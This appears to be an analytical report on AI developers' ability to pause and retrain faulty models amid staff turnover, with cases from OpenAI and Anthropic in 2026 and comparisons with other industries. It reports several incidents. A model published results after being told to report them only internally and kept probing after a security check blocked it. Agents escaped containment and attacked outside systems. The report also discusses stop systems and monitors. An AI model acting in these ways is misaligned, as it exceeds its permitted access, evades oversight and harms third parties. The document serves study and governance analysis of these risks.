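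Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that, under either arrangement, each developer should publish how many of its decisions staff challenged beforehand and how many changed as a result. They consider the number of changed decisions more informative than the number of stops, because a good challenge often makes a stop unnecessary. They also want the challengers' pay and promotion not to depend on the decision going ahead. A company could inflate the count by recording trivial objections, but the count would still reveal more about the challengers' standing than an organisation chart would.

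### What people do after they leave

Someone who leaves a developer may still improve the safety of AI elsewhere. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their company in 2021. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic in 2024, and Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, went to Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab. Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. The evaluation team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center later became METR, so he helped create the organisation that investigated OpenAI five years after he left the company.

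When safety staff move to a rival company, some of the capacity to correct models is lost. A researcher's general methods are useful anywhere, and if they are published, the old employer can use them too. But the old employer loses what the researcher knows about how a particular model was trained, and that knowledge is almost useless at a rival. If cautious researchers gather at the developer they trust most, its models may become safer while other developers' models become more dangerous. An uncorrected model at any one company could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

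Others leave to warn the public. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman followed. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Coxon may have hastened these responses, but the Hugging Face breach had already alarmed many of the same people, and NPR reported that the breach had contributed to his decision to resign.

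Leaving also limits what a person can do to prevent harm. Coxon needed no secret information to warn about the direction of the whole industry, but he is now much less likely to learn of the next specific fault in an Anthropic model, and he can no longer argue for a pause in a meeting. Hubinger gave a similar warning and kept both his access and his position. Staying may therefore do more good when managers listen to the person, though someone they have stopped listening to gives up much less by leaving.

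### What would show that a developer can no longer retrain a model

Engineers who specialise in pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing systems usually do most of the work of training a large model, with safety researchers in other roles. A developer that lost its whole safety team could therefore probably still retrain a faulty model, but it might be unable to work out what had caused the fault or to tell whether the new model still had it. If the new model kept the fault but had learned to pass the old tests, the result would be worse than no repair, because the company would trust it.

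Only a few kinds of evidence would show that a company had lost skill when safety staff left, and the most direct is a drill. Engineers could plant a fault in a copy of a model, without telling the safety staff what it was, and measure how long the staff took to find the cause, retrain the copy and confirm that the fault was gone. If the drill took a week one year and two months the next, after several specialists had left, the company would have lost skill. The company could also ask a second group to repeat an earlier stage of training from the written records alone. If the group failed, the company had been relying on what a few people remembered.

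Records of real repairs would also help, especially any the company delayed or abandoned because it had nobody to do the work. No developer has published such a case. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had reached the internet, but nothing suggests that a staff shortage was the reason.

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in spring 2025 is the best public evidence that a developer can still repair a model after losing safety staff. The company found the cause of the model's flattery even though it had already lost the Superalignment team, the AGI Readiness team and perhaps half of its original AGI safety staff. But millions of users could see that fault, and it arose in the last stage of training, where repairs are easiest. The episode is little evidence of whether OpenAI could find a subtle fault in a base model, or whether it still could after the departures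 of 2026.

The number of safety staff who leave a developer does not show whether it can still repair its model. A hypothetical company with 80 safety staff could lose 40 of them, which would be widely reported, and still be able to make the repair because three people who had done each step before remained. Another company of the same size could lose only two people, the only ones who understood how its reward signals affected one another, and may not discover what it has lost until it attempts a repair.

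## What happened when OpenAI had to stop training in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI lost its head of safety and much of its senior management, and it also had to correct several of its models. It withdrew one model from use by its own staff, stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer, and stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days in the autumn. No other developer has come as close to a real test of whether upheaval among a company's leaders leaves it unable to stop training.

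### Who ran OpenAI in 2026

Sam Altman remained chief executive throughout, and most of the changes were one level below him. Parekh lists the departures, drawing on reporting by The Verge. In April, OpenAI lost the head of its video generator, Sora, its vice-president for science and the technology chief of its business applications. Fidji Simo, who ran product, and the chief marketing officer both went on medical leave. Simo stepped down in July, a few weeks after OpenAI had filed for a stock market listing. In August, the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, left after eight months, and Brad Lightcap, who had been chief operating officer for years, announced his departure.

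Greg Brockman, the company's president, took over most of their work. He took charge of products when Simo went on leave, and a later reorganisation gave him almost all of the commercial business. By late August he ran OpenAI's day-to-day operations and reported only to Altman. In November 2023, Brockman had resigned in support of Altman within hours of Altman's firing. When asked about the departures on CNBC, he said that he and Altman were both "a constant".

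Several senior safety staff left in the same period. Besides Johannes Heidecke, they included Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year, according to Axios.

Unlike in 2023, nobody was fighting over who ran the company. The departures came over several months and put more power in the hands of two of its founders. An engineer ordered to stop a run in August 2026 knew whose order it was, whereas OpenAI's staff had three chief executives in three days in 2023. The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence of how OpenAI coped with turnover and the loss of specialists, but weak evidence of how it would cope with a leadership dispute.

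Parekh thinks the changes, which removed layers of management, were mostly deliberate preparation for a listing. Having fewer layers probably makes a stop quicker to approve, but it also leaves fewer people senior enough to argue for one. The executive responsible for OpenAI's revenue now has only Altman above him.

### The model that staff stopped using

OpenAI disclosed the earliest of these stops on 20 July 2026. It had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and in May it announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. A limited group of staff was using the model under monitoring. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, staff told it to report its results only on an internal channel, but it published them on a public website. In another, it kept trying to obtain other systems' private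 solutions to a problem after a security check blocked it.

OpenAI took the public post down quickly, but other entrants in the contest had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The harm was trivial, but stopping a model does not take back anything it has already released.

The company paused the staff's access while it built new safeguards. It has not said who decided this or how long the pause lasted. On 20 July it wrote that it had restored limited access several weeks earlier, so the pause had probably ended by about the end of June. That was before OpenAI merged its safety and research teams and discovered the attack on Hugging Face, so the pause is evidence about the organisation as it was before the summer's changes.

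In explaining its decision to restart training, OpenAI said staff had recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and rerun them with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the low-severity cases, the model tried to end every process it had permission to end on a machine, and failed only because the attempt timed out. Another reviewer might have rated that as more severe. OpenAI also conceded that the model would not necessarily misbehave in the same way each time, which makes a clean replay less reassuring.

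In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing and for publishing the details, but questioned whether the repair went deep enough. Adding a monitor does not remove a model's tendency to get around its instructions whenever this helps it finish a task. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions, but most of the measures it described were ways to catch misbehaviour or let users see it.

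### The summer pause and its uncertain dates

The breach of Hugging Face led to a much larger stop. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that an internal service the escaped agents were using became unstable and failed on 4 July, and that staff began to treat this as a security incident the next day. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that on 20 July OpenAI discovered the agents attacking Hugging Face and moved to shut them down. If both accounts are right, staff knew something was wrong for about two weeks before they discovered the attack.

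Besides pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then cleared the other jobs one at a time. When OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research given priority. The largest planned training run was also on hold. Work on customer products and some other research continued.

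The announcement did not give a start date, as the technology news site TechSpot pointed out. The Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the pause in July, and Kahn places its start in late July, although the timing of the announcement makes it look like an August event. A two-week pause in reinforcement learning that began in late July would have ended by mid-August at the latest, so it was probably over before the public heard of it.

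The earlier date also helps identify the cause. OpenAI blamed both the breach and Astra's hacking abilities, but it did not reach its decision about Astra until 7 August. If reinforcement learning had stopped in late July, the breach was probably the main trigger, though the company may already have had worries about Astra. Senator Bernie Sanders posted a threat on 10 August, and TechSpot wondered how much it had influenced OpenAI. If these dates are right, the threat came too late to have started the pause, but it could have affected what the company announced.

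OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). That may be true of security work it had already planned, but it is hard to apply to the pause in running models with tools, because OpenAI itself wrote that this pause immediately followed the breach.

The announcement of the decision listed only "OpenAI" as its author. Altman defended the decision on social media, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters. Pachocki was among the senior researchers who resigned in protest when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, so at least one person who defied the board that year was publicly defending a costly stop less than three years later.

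OpenAI set no threshold or date for starting the largest run. It first wanted to learn from smaller runs how its models behaved, whether its safeguards worked and how well aligned the models were. A company that wanted to resume early could easily decide that it had learned enough. But an open-ended hold is harder to treat as a formality than a fixed two weeks, since staff cannot wait for it to expire.

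Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI's revenue was then running at over $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day, so even the higher estimate was less than four hours' revenue. The delay to research must have cost far more, although OpenAI has not put a figure on it. According to the Financial Times figures that Parekh cites, OpenAI's annualised revenue still grew by 35% in the part of the quarter that included the pause, because customers kept buying a model it had already released.

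### From 20 September to 1 October

On Sunday 20 September, an agent working on an information-search task during training sent messages from a closed environment to a public chatbot. An alert went off within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic stop failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

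If this was a top-priority alert, staff took about five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule allowed. The published timings do not separate time spent working out what had happened from time spent trying to stop the run.

OpenAI considered the incident less severe than earlier ones, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). An agent putting questions to a chatbot could do little damage in two and a half hours. But hundreds of agents had taken part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and a group like that could do a great deal of damage in the same time.

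The press and the company disagree about when the wider pause began. Condon wrote that OpenAI decided to halt development on Friday 25 September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI later gave the dates as 20 September to 1 October. Most likely, the company stopped on Sunday 20 September and told the public that Friday. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, wrote at the time that work with its most capable models "remains stopped", which suggests that the halt was already under way.

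The pause covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies build on OpenAI's models kept running. OpenAI set two conditions for restarting. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and it had to test the system further with simulated attacks. These conditions were more specific than those it had set in August for its largest run, but they did not require anyone outside the company to agree that it had met them. OpenAI added that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

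OpenAI planned a new run with more work on alignment instead of resuming training of the model involved. According to 北京商报, the training had already penalised this sort of escape, so continuing with the same penalties might well have produced the same behaviour. Giving up a run costs more than pausing one, and this decision is the clearest public sign that OpenAI's leaders would still discard work they had paid for. To prove that retraining worked, OpenAI would still have to show that the new model behaves differently under the same conditions.

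### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes training frontier models in an environment with no internet connection. The company attacked the new barriers with its strongest models and found further weaknesses. In November, OpenAI did not claim that the barriers were impossible to breach.

OpenAI has also changed how it stops a job. Its Control Room system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞 explains that the system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if no researcher has written a stop function into the job. The remaining delay comes from stored permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they alert security staff and the job stops automatically. This step failed in September,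 so outsiders have good reason to ask how often OpenAI tests it.

Control Room is useful in a governance crisis because it depends less on individuals. If the researcher who set up a job has resigned, someone else can still stop it. OpenAI also designed Control Room to cut off output from its research models if the system fails. If it failed after the engineers who maintain it left, the models would stop instead of running unsupervised. Leaders could still order staff to bypass Control Room.

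*Managing frontier AI risk* also describes two safety reviews that a model must pass, one before it moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. OpenAI said it had held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards. Holding back a finished model is stronger evidence of a company's willingness to stop than a brief training pause, because the delay directly affects sales, but OpenAI gave few details about the GPT-6.1 Astra delay.

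None of these changes helps with an incident that nobody notices, and OpenAI's record of stopping promptly covers only the incidents it caught. In June, one of its agents got around the restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes health statistics, and the Australian authorities learned of it only in September. Kahn reported that the research company Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI did not reply when he asked about it. EconoTimes reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from testing environments, and asked the court to order safeguards.

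### Withdrawing and restoring released models

The three stops at OpenAI affected models in training, in testing or in use by its own staff. Taking a model away from paying customers is harder, and the evidence about that comes from other episodes.

OpenAI's one-day rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 caused customers little disruption, since they lost only a few days' worth of changes and could keep using the model.

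Four months later, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had grown attached to the older model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. It is encouraging that the company could bring back a retired model almost at once, but less encouraging about its willingness to keep a model withdrawn when customers object. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o as part of a product launch, so it gave up little by changing its mind. If it had withdrawn the model as dangerous, the same customers would probably have complained just as loudly, and they would have known that complaining works. Customers can put pressure on OpenAI by threatening to cancel their subscriptions, though they have less power than its staff had in 2023.

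The US government forced Anthropic's longest known withdrawal. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Because Anthropic had little choice, the episode is not evidence either way of its willingness to stop. It does show that a developer can take its best models off the market for 19 days without lasting damage, since Anthropic earned more in the quarter that began on the day they returned than in the first half of the year. A voluntary withdrawal might have done more damage, because customers could blame the government for this one.

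The government's order also removed the usual worry about competitors' reactions, at least inside Anthropic, where nobody had to persuade colleagues that a stop was worth the lost sales. Managers who order a stop themselves have to persuade their colleagues first, and may have to do so again each week the stop continues.

### Why Anthropic did not pause in August

Anthropic had its own incidents that summer but decided against a pause. On 14 August, it pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as the report's safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the safeguards working as described, and Anthropic was the main judge of whether they did.

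Anthropic's incidents also differed from OpenAI's. Its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, but they had not had to break out of a closed environment, because somebody had given them internet access by mistake. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic found three such incidents when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, and that two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. If a badly configured test is to blame, a developer can correct the test and go on training. But that correction does not explain why the models acted as they did once they were online, and further training without an answer could make the problem worse.

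The same newspaper reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, froze the configuration of some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused nonessential training. If that is right, the two companies' actions in 2026 differed less than their announcements did. By late November, Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

OpenAI announced a larger stop than Anthropic, even though OpenAI had seen many departures while Anthropic's founders were firmly in charge and its safety framework had scored higher than any other. This doesn't fit the expectation that a more stable company will be more cautious, but two companies are too few to support a general rule. A serious and embarrassing failure seems to have influenced the decision to pause more than the stability of either company's management did.

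### Whether the board's committee was involved

The Safety and Security Committee's role in the stops is still unclear. In its November statement, OpenAI said the committee oversees decisions at each stage from research to release. That could mean it ordered the stops, approved them beforehand or heard about them afterwards.

The timing suggests that staff and managers acted first. A committee of part-time members probably did not order a stop on the Sunday of the September incident, although it could have insisted that the wider pause continue until 1 October. Zico Kolter, its chair, has testified that it formally requested two delays, but that testimony was in May, before the events of the summer.

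Dated minutes or a statement from Kolter would settle the question. California's lawsuit might also reveal the answer, as Musk's lawsuit revealed most of what is known about 2023. Until then, the safest assumption is that OpenAI's managers decided to stop and the committee did not object. If so, the events of 2026 are not evidence that a board could halt training against a chief executive's wishes, which is what the committee's powers are meant for.

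### How hard a test it was

In 2026, OpenAI staff noticed faults, stopped large amounts of work, abandoned a training run and built a faster way to stop the next one. This is strong evidence that the company could still stop a dangerous model after the crisis of 2023 and the loss of so many safety staff.

It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that OpenAI now stops only when outsiders are watching. The summer pause followed a public attack on another company. The September pause seems to have begun five days before the public knew of the incident behind it, so publicity about that incident cannot have forced the decision. But by late September the Senate was investigating the Hugging Face breach and Altman had publicly backed a call for the industry to slow down, so being caught carrying on would have been very embarrassing for OpenAI. Only the pause in staff access to the long-running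 model happened under roughly normal conditions, and it was the smallest of the three.

Some political pressure was against stopping. Condon quotes President Trump as saying in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for a slowdown had contributed to an antitrust lawsuit, a risk for any developers that agree to slow down together. OpenAI paused anyway, which is some evidence that its leaders were not merely doing what politicians wanted.

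OpenAI's own staff probably also pushed for the pause. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that even more of the company's researchers would have left without a pause in August. The threat of mass departures forced OpenAI's board to reverse its decision about the company's leader in 2023, and a similar threat may have helped bring about the 2026 pause, since specialists who are hard to replace can influence a company's safety decisions as well as its choice of leader. They have less influence if the employees most likely to leave over safety have already gone.

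The training pauses were short and did not interrupt OpenAI's products. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, about a month after saying it could not rule out that the model had reached its top danger level. The company may have put adequate safeguards in place by then, but it also had strong commercial reasons to release the model. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that customers used Astra so heavily that OpenAI ran short of computing power and temporarily closed its $200-a-month plan to new subscribers. In early August, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* had called commercial pressure the real test of the slowdown. The training pauses did not settle whether a slowdown would withstand that pressure, because OpenAI could keep selling its released models throughout them.

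A longer stop would also have given competitors more time to pull ahead. In September, Altman raised with his staff the idea of a coordinated pause. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported that the company was calling for common limits, partly because its own pause had hurt it competitively. If leaders say that stopping alone for 11 days hurt the company, they would probably be very reluctant to stop alone for six months.

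Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats in 2023, welcomed the August announcement as a possible model for others. She argued that the length of a delay matters less than whether developers give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety. Another model got online 33 days after OpenAI announced its new safeguards on 18 August, so by that measure the summer pause was too short, or OpenAI used the time on the wrong problems.

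## What ownership changes did to safety in other industries

OpenAI stopped much of its training during a year of upheaval, but nobody can know what it would have done in a calmer year. There are too few frontier developers to compare those that changed hands with those that did not. Economists can make that comparison in other industries, where some owners sold their nursing homes, hospitals or power plants and others kept theirs.

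Studies of ownership changes usually use difference-in-differences, which measures how much safety changed at the sold sites and subtracts the change at other sites over the same years. If accidents rose from 20 to 26 at sold sites and from 20 to 22 elsewhere, the method attributes four of the six extra accidents to the sale. It gives the wrong answer if buyers pick sites where safety was about to get worse or better anyway.

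### Nursing homes and hospitals

Private-equity firms buy companies, mostly with borrowed money that the companies must repay, and usually try to sell them within three to seven years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied what happened to patients when such firms bought US nursing homes. The firms bought 1,674 of the roughly 12,400 for-profit homes in the data, in 128 deals. The researchers followed 4.2 million short-stay patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. About one in six of these patients died in the home or within 90 days of leaving it.

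In a plain comparison, patients' death rate was 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%, higher after a purchase. This probably understates the effect, because the homes admitted healthier patients once they had new owners. To correct for this, the researchers compared patients by how close they lived to each kind of home. People tend to choose a home nearby, so when a private-equity firm buys the nearest one, they become more likely to end up in a private-equity home for reasons unrelated to their health. By this method, private-equity ownership raised the chance of death by about two percentage points, or 11%. The researchers estimate that it caused about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

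The larger estimate depends on the unprovable assumption that distance affects a patient's survival only through the choice of home. Patients who lived near private-equity homes were very similar in age and illness to those who lived farther away, which makes the assumption more plausible. Private-equity firms preferred large, urban homes with low ratings, so the result may not apply to homes they did not buy. An earlier study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence that quality fell, but it did not measure deaths.

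The nursing homes' accounts suggest that the money went to interest and rent. After a purchase, interest payments more than tripled and rent rose by about 77%, while nursing assistants and practical nurses, who do most of the daily care, worked about 3% fewer hours per patient. In one of the largest deals, the Carlyle Group bought the HCR ManorCare chain for about $6.3 billion in 2007, borrowing three-quarters of the money. Four years later it sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, and the homes then had to pay rent on them. The chain went bankrupt in 2018.

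A milder version of the same problem appeared in hospitals after private-equity firms bought them. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared about 662,000 Medicare stays at 51 of these hospitals with 4.2 million stays at 259 similar hospitals, covering up to three years before and after each purchase. Complications that patients acquire in hospital, such as falls and infections, rose by 25.4% relative to the other hospitals, or 4.6 more per 10,000 stays. Bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes inserted into a large vein, rose by 38% even though the purchased hospitals inserted 16% fewer lines.

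Deaths in the hospitals fell slightly. But the hospitals were admitting somewhat younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere, and 30 days after discharge there was no clear difference in deaths. Looking only at deaths in hospital would have suggested that the new owners had improved care. The study's main weakness is that private-equity firms may have chosen these hospitals for reasons the data do not record. Kannan and colleagues therefore say their findings do not imply causation.

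### Nuclear plants and workplace injuries

Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept any profit. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the sold reactors with those the utilities kept and found that safety improved after the sales. Fires, unplanned power changes, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell, although the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The plants also produced more electricity. In a summary of the research, Hausman suggests that the new owners managed and maintained their plants better because shutdowns were expensive. A working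 reactor costs little to run, so its owner loses a large profit every day it is shut down.

The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. The replication is not evidence that the sales made reactors more dangerous.

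Neither analysis could measure the risk of a catastrophe, because there were no catastrophes to count. Hausman assumed that plants with fewer small failures also have a lower risk of disaster. That assumption is reasonable when the danger comes from a worn valve or a careless crew, but less reasonable when it comes from a rare combination of faults that does not show up in the routine figures.

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates fell substantially and stayed lower after private-equity firms bought publicly traded American companies. The University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* reports a fall of 11% to 15% and attributes the data to a government survey of workplace injuries and illnesses. The companies also committed fewer safety violations.

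In a 2018 version of the paper, Cohn and colleagues reported no such fall at companies that were already private before the purchase. They linked the improvement to relief from the stock market's pressure for quick results. If they are right, a stock market listing like Anthropic's could have the opposite effect, although joining the market may not simply reverse the effects of leaving it.

The study's main weakness is that private-equity firms choose which companies to buy and may prefer those whose safety is easy to improve. The injury figures also come from employers, and workers who fear for their jobs may not report an injury. Cohn and colleagues thought such underreporting was unlikely to explain the fall in injuries, because the fall was no larger at companies that cut more jobs.

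### Why the results differ

The industries differed in how much an unsafe site cost its owner and in what outsiders could do about it:

| Industry | Safety after the sale | Cost of poor safety to the owner | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | More deaths | Low, since public programmes paid a set daily rate whatever the quality | Publish ratings, and refuse Medicare payment if there were too few registered nurses |
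| Hospitals | More complications, but no clear change in deaths after 30 days | Some, since Medicare paid less to hospitals with many complications | Reduce payments |
| Nuclear reactors | Possibly better, with no sign of harm | High, since a shutdown stopped all sales | Shut down the plant |
| Listed companies | Fewer injuries | Some, through lost work, lawsuits and low morale | Inspect and fine |

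Owners had the strongest financial reason to prevent accidents at nuclear plants and the weakest at nursing homes, where admissions rose about 3% after a purchase even as official ratings fell. The University of Texas at Austin's *Workplace Injuries Decline After Private Equity Buyouts* describes a similar incentive in ordinary workplaces, where an injury can stop work while managers investigate.

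Hospitals fit this explanation less well, because their complications rose even though Medicare recorded them and paid hospitals less for poor results. The penalty may have been smaller than what the owners saved, for instance by employing fewer nurses. Recording failures and penalizing them is therefore not always enough to keep them from increasing.

The best evidence that regulation matters comes from the nursing homes, where the same owners faced stricter rules for some staff than for others. Medicare checks whether a home has enough registered nurses, the most highly qualified group. Their hours rose by about 10% after a purchase, while the hours of less qualified staff fell. Gupta and colleagues also offer another explanation, that managers kept registered nurses because these nurses matter most to the quality of care. Either way, an inspector who checked only the number of registered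 nurses would have seen an improvement while deaths were rising.

For nuclear power, Hausman stresses that the result depends on a regulator able to close unsafe plants, and that it may not hold for a plant near the end of its life, whose owner has little future profit to protect. Wolak and Taylor, who compare the regulation of nuclear and financial risk, also credit the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a non-profit the industry set up to monitor its own plants. Managers still have a lot of influence under strict rules. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, note that safety varies widely between companies even in high-risk industries with strict standards.

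Debt probably contributed to the harm in nursing homes, since quality fell more at homes that owed more before the purchase. But private-equity firms also borrow heavily to buy other kinds of company, and injuries fell at the publicly traded companies they bought, so debt cannot be the whole explanation.

A change of management can also affect performance when the owner stays the same. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) cites a study of Indian states that moved their coal-fired power plants into separate state-owned companies, after which forced outages fell by 25%. Reliability is not the same as safety, but some effects that people attribute to new owners may come from new managers.

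### Skills that written records miss

None of these studies measured whether an organisation could still make a difficult repair after its owners or staff changed. Its ability to do so depends partly on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing a job and never fully write down.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design, argued in The Independent that the ability to build such weapons could partly disappear if designers stopped work and trained no successors, even though the physics would still be in print. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium and enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work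 that the physicists had underestimated.

The United States lost the ability to make a material code-named Fogbank, which it used in W76 nuclear warheads. It had produced Fogbank in the 1980s, but had demolished the plant by the time it needed more to refurbish the warheads. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration had kept few records of the process and that almost all the expert staff had retired or left, The Herald reported. In *Nuclear Weapons*, GAO said the agency had raised costs and delayed the refurbishment programme by not dealing properly with a known risk.

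Fogbank is therefore an imperfect example of an organisation that kept its documents and lost only the skill. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the $69 million cost overrun to bad management and denies that it proves a lack of expertise. But better records might not have been enough. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* cites a Los Alamos article that traced the trouble to an impurity, which was present in the original ingredients but removed by modern purification. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s did not know that the process needed the impurity, so they could not have recorded that requirement.

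The agency eventually solved the problem. The agency said, in answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published, that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old, and that losing experienced staff had made it harder to restart production. Nuclear Watch New Mexico thinks the work mainly needed priority. On either account, an organisation can recover a lost skill if it has time, which a developer with a dangerous model may not have.

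AI developers are better placed than the Fogbank plant. Their code, data and checkpoints are already digital, so they can keep a much fuller record, and they train new models all the time, which keeps the skill in use. But a team can have a record of every setting without knowing which ones matter. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, came from several changes acting together, and a new team with the same files might have taken much longer to work that out.

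### How an AI developer compares

A frontier developer has some of the same reasons to be careful as a nuclear plant owner, because a public failure can drive away business customers. But an unsafe reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, whereas a developer can pause training and keep selling its released models, as OpenAI did. A fault in an unreleased model may therefore cost its owner very little until it causes harm outside the company. Some faults please customers at first, as GPT-4o's flattery did. In those cases a developer is more like a nursing home, whose customers struggle to judge the quality of care.

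Outsiders can see only some of an AI developer's failures. The attack on Hugging Face became public, but even victims can miss a quieter intrusion, as two companies did when Anthropic's models got into their systems. Figures on unplanned shutdowns can be compared across nuclear plants in the United States, which made Hausman's study possible. No such figures exist for how often AI agents escape their restrictions or how quickly staff stop them.

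Regulation is also weaker for AI developers than for nuclear plants. A nuclear regulator inspects plants routinely and can close one that falls short of known standards. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, it relied on export controls. New owners of an AI developer would therefore have less reason than new owners of a nuclear plant to expect a shutdown if they cut safety work.

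Large fixed payments put pressure on AI developers much as interest and rent did on nursing homes. But much of the nursing homes' debt paid for the acquisition of the homes, while a developer's payments buy computers that can help correct a model.

These similarities are a reason for concern about a new owner, but the 11% increase in nursing home deaths and the 25% increase in hospital complications are not reliable estimates for AI. Those figures are averages over many sites and several years, for harms common enough to count. The worry about a frontier developer is that it might fail to stop one dangerous model, perhaps within hours. Most changes of ownership at AI developers have also been mergers, sales to technology companies or stock market listings, which do not load a company with debt as a private-equity purchase does.

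The direction of the effect is uncertain too. A new owner could make a developer safer, especially by relieving pressure for quick results. Buyers of listed companies apparently made those companies safer for workers. But the nursing home study suggests that new owners may protect the safety work that outsiders check and cut the work that they don't. At an AI developer, published tests of new models would probably survive a change of owner. It would be easier to cut the monitoring of models that only staff use, or the time that experienced people spend on odd results, because customers and regulators would be unlikely to notice until something went wrong.

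## Safeguards that do not depend on the current leadership

If new owners mostly protect the safety work that outsiders check, developers can let outsiders check more of it. Developers can also decide in advance when work must stop, and build systems that stop it without waiting for an executive. They tried both approaches in 2026. None of these arrangements has yet been through a change of chief executive or owner, so the only evidence of how well they would last is their terms and a few months of use.

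### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why they are needed. Outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. An embedded assessor can also see whether the developer's monitors cover every model in use, and what staff do when a model misbehaves.

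Dario Amodei promised employee-level access for independent researchers in September 2026, and Anthropic began giving it to six people from the evaluator METR in October. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

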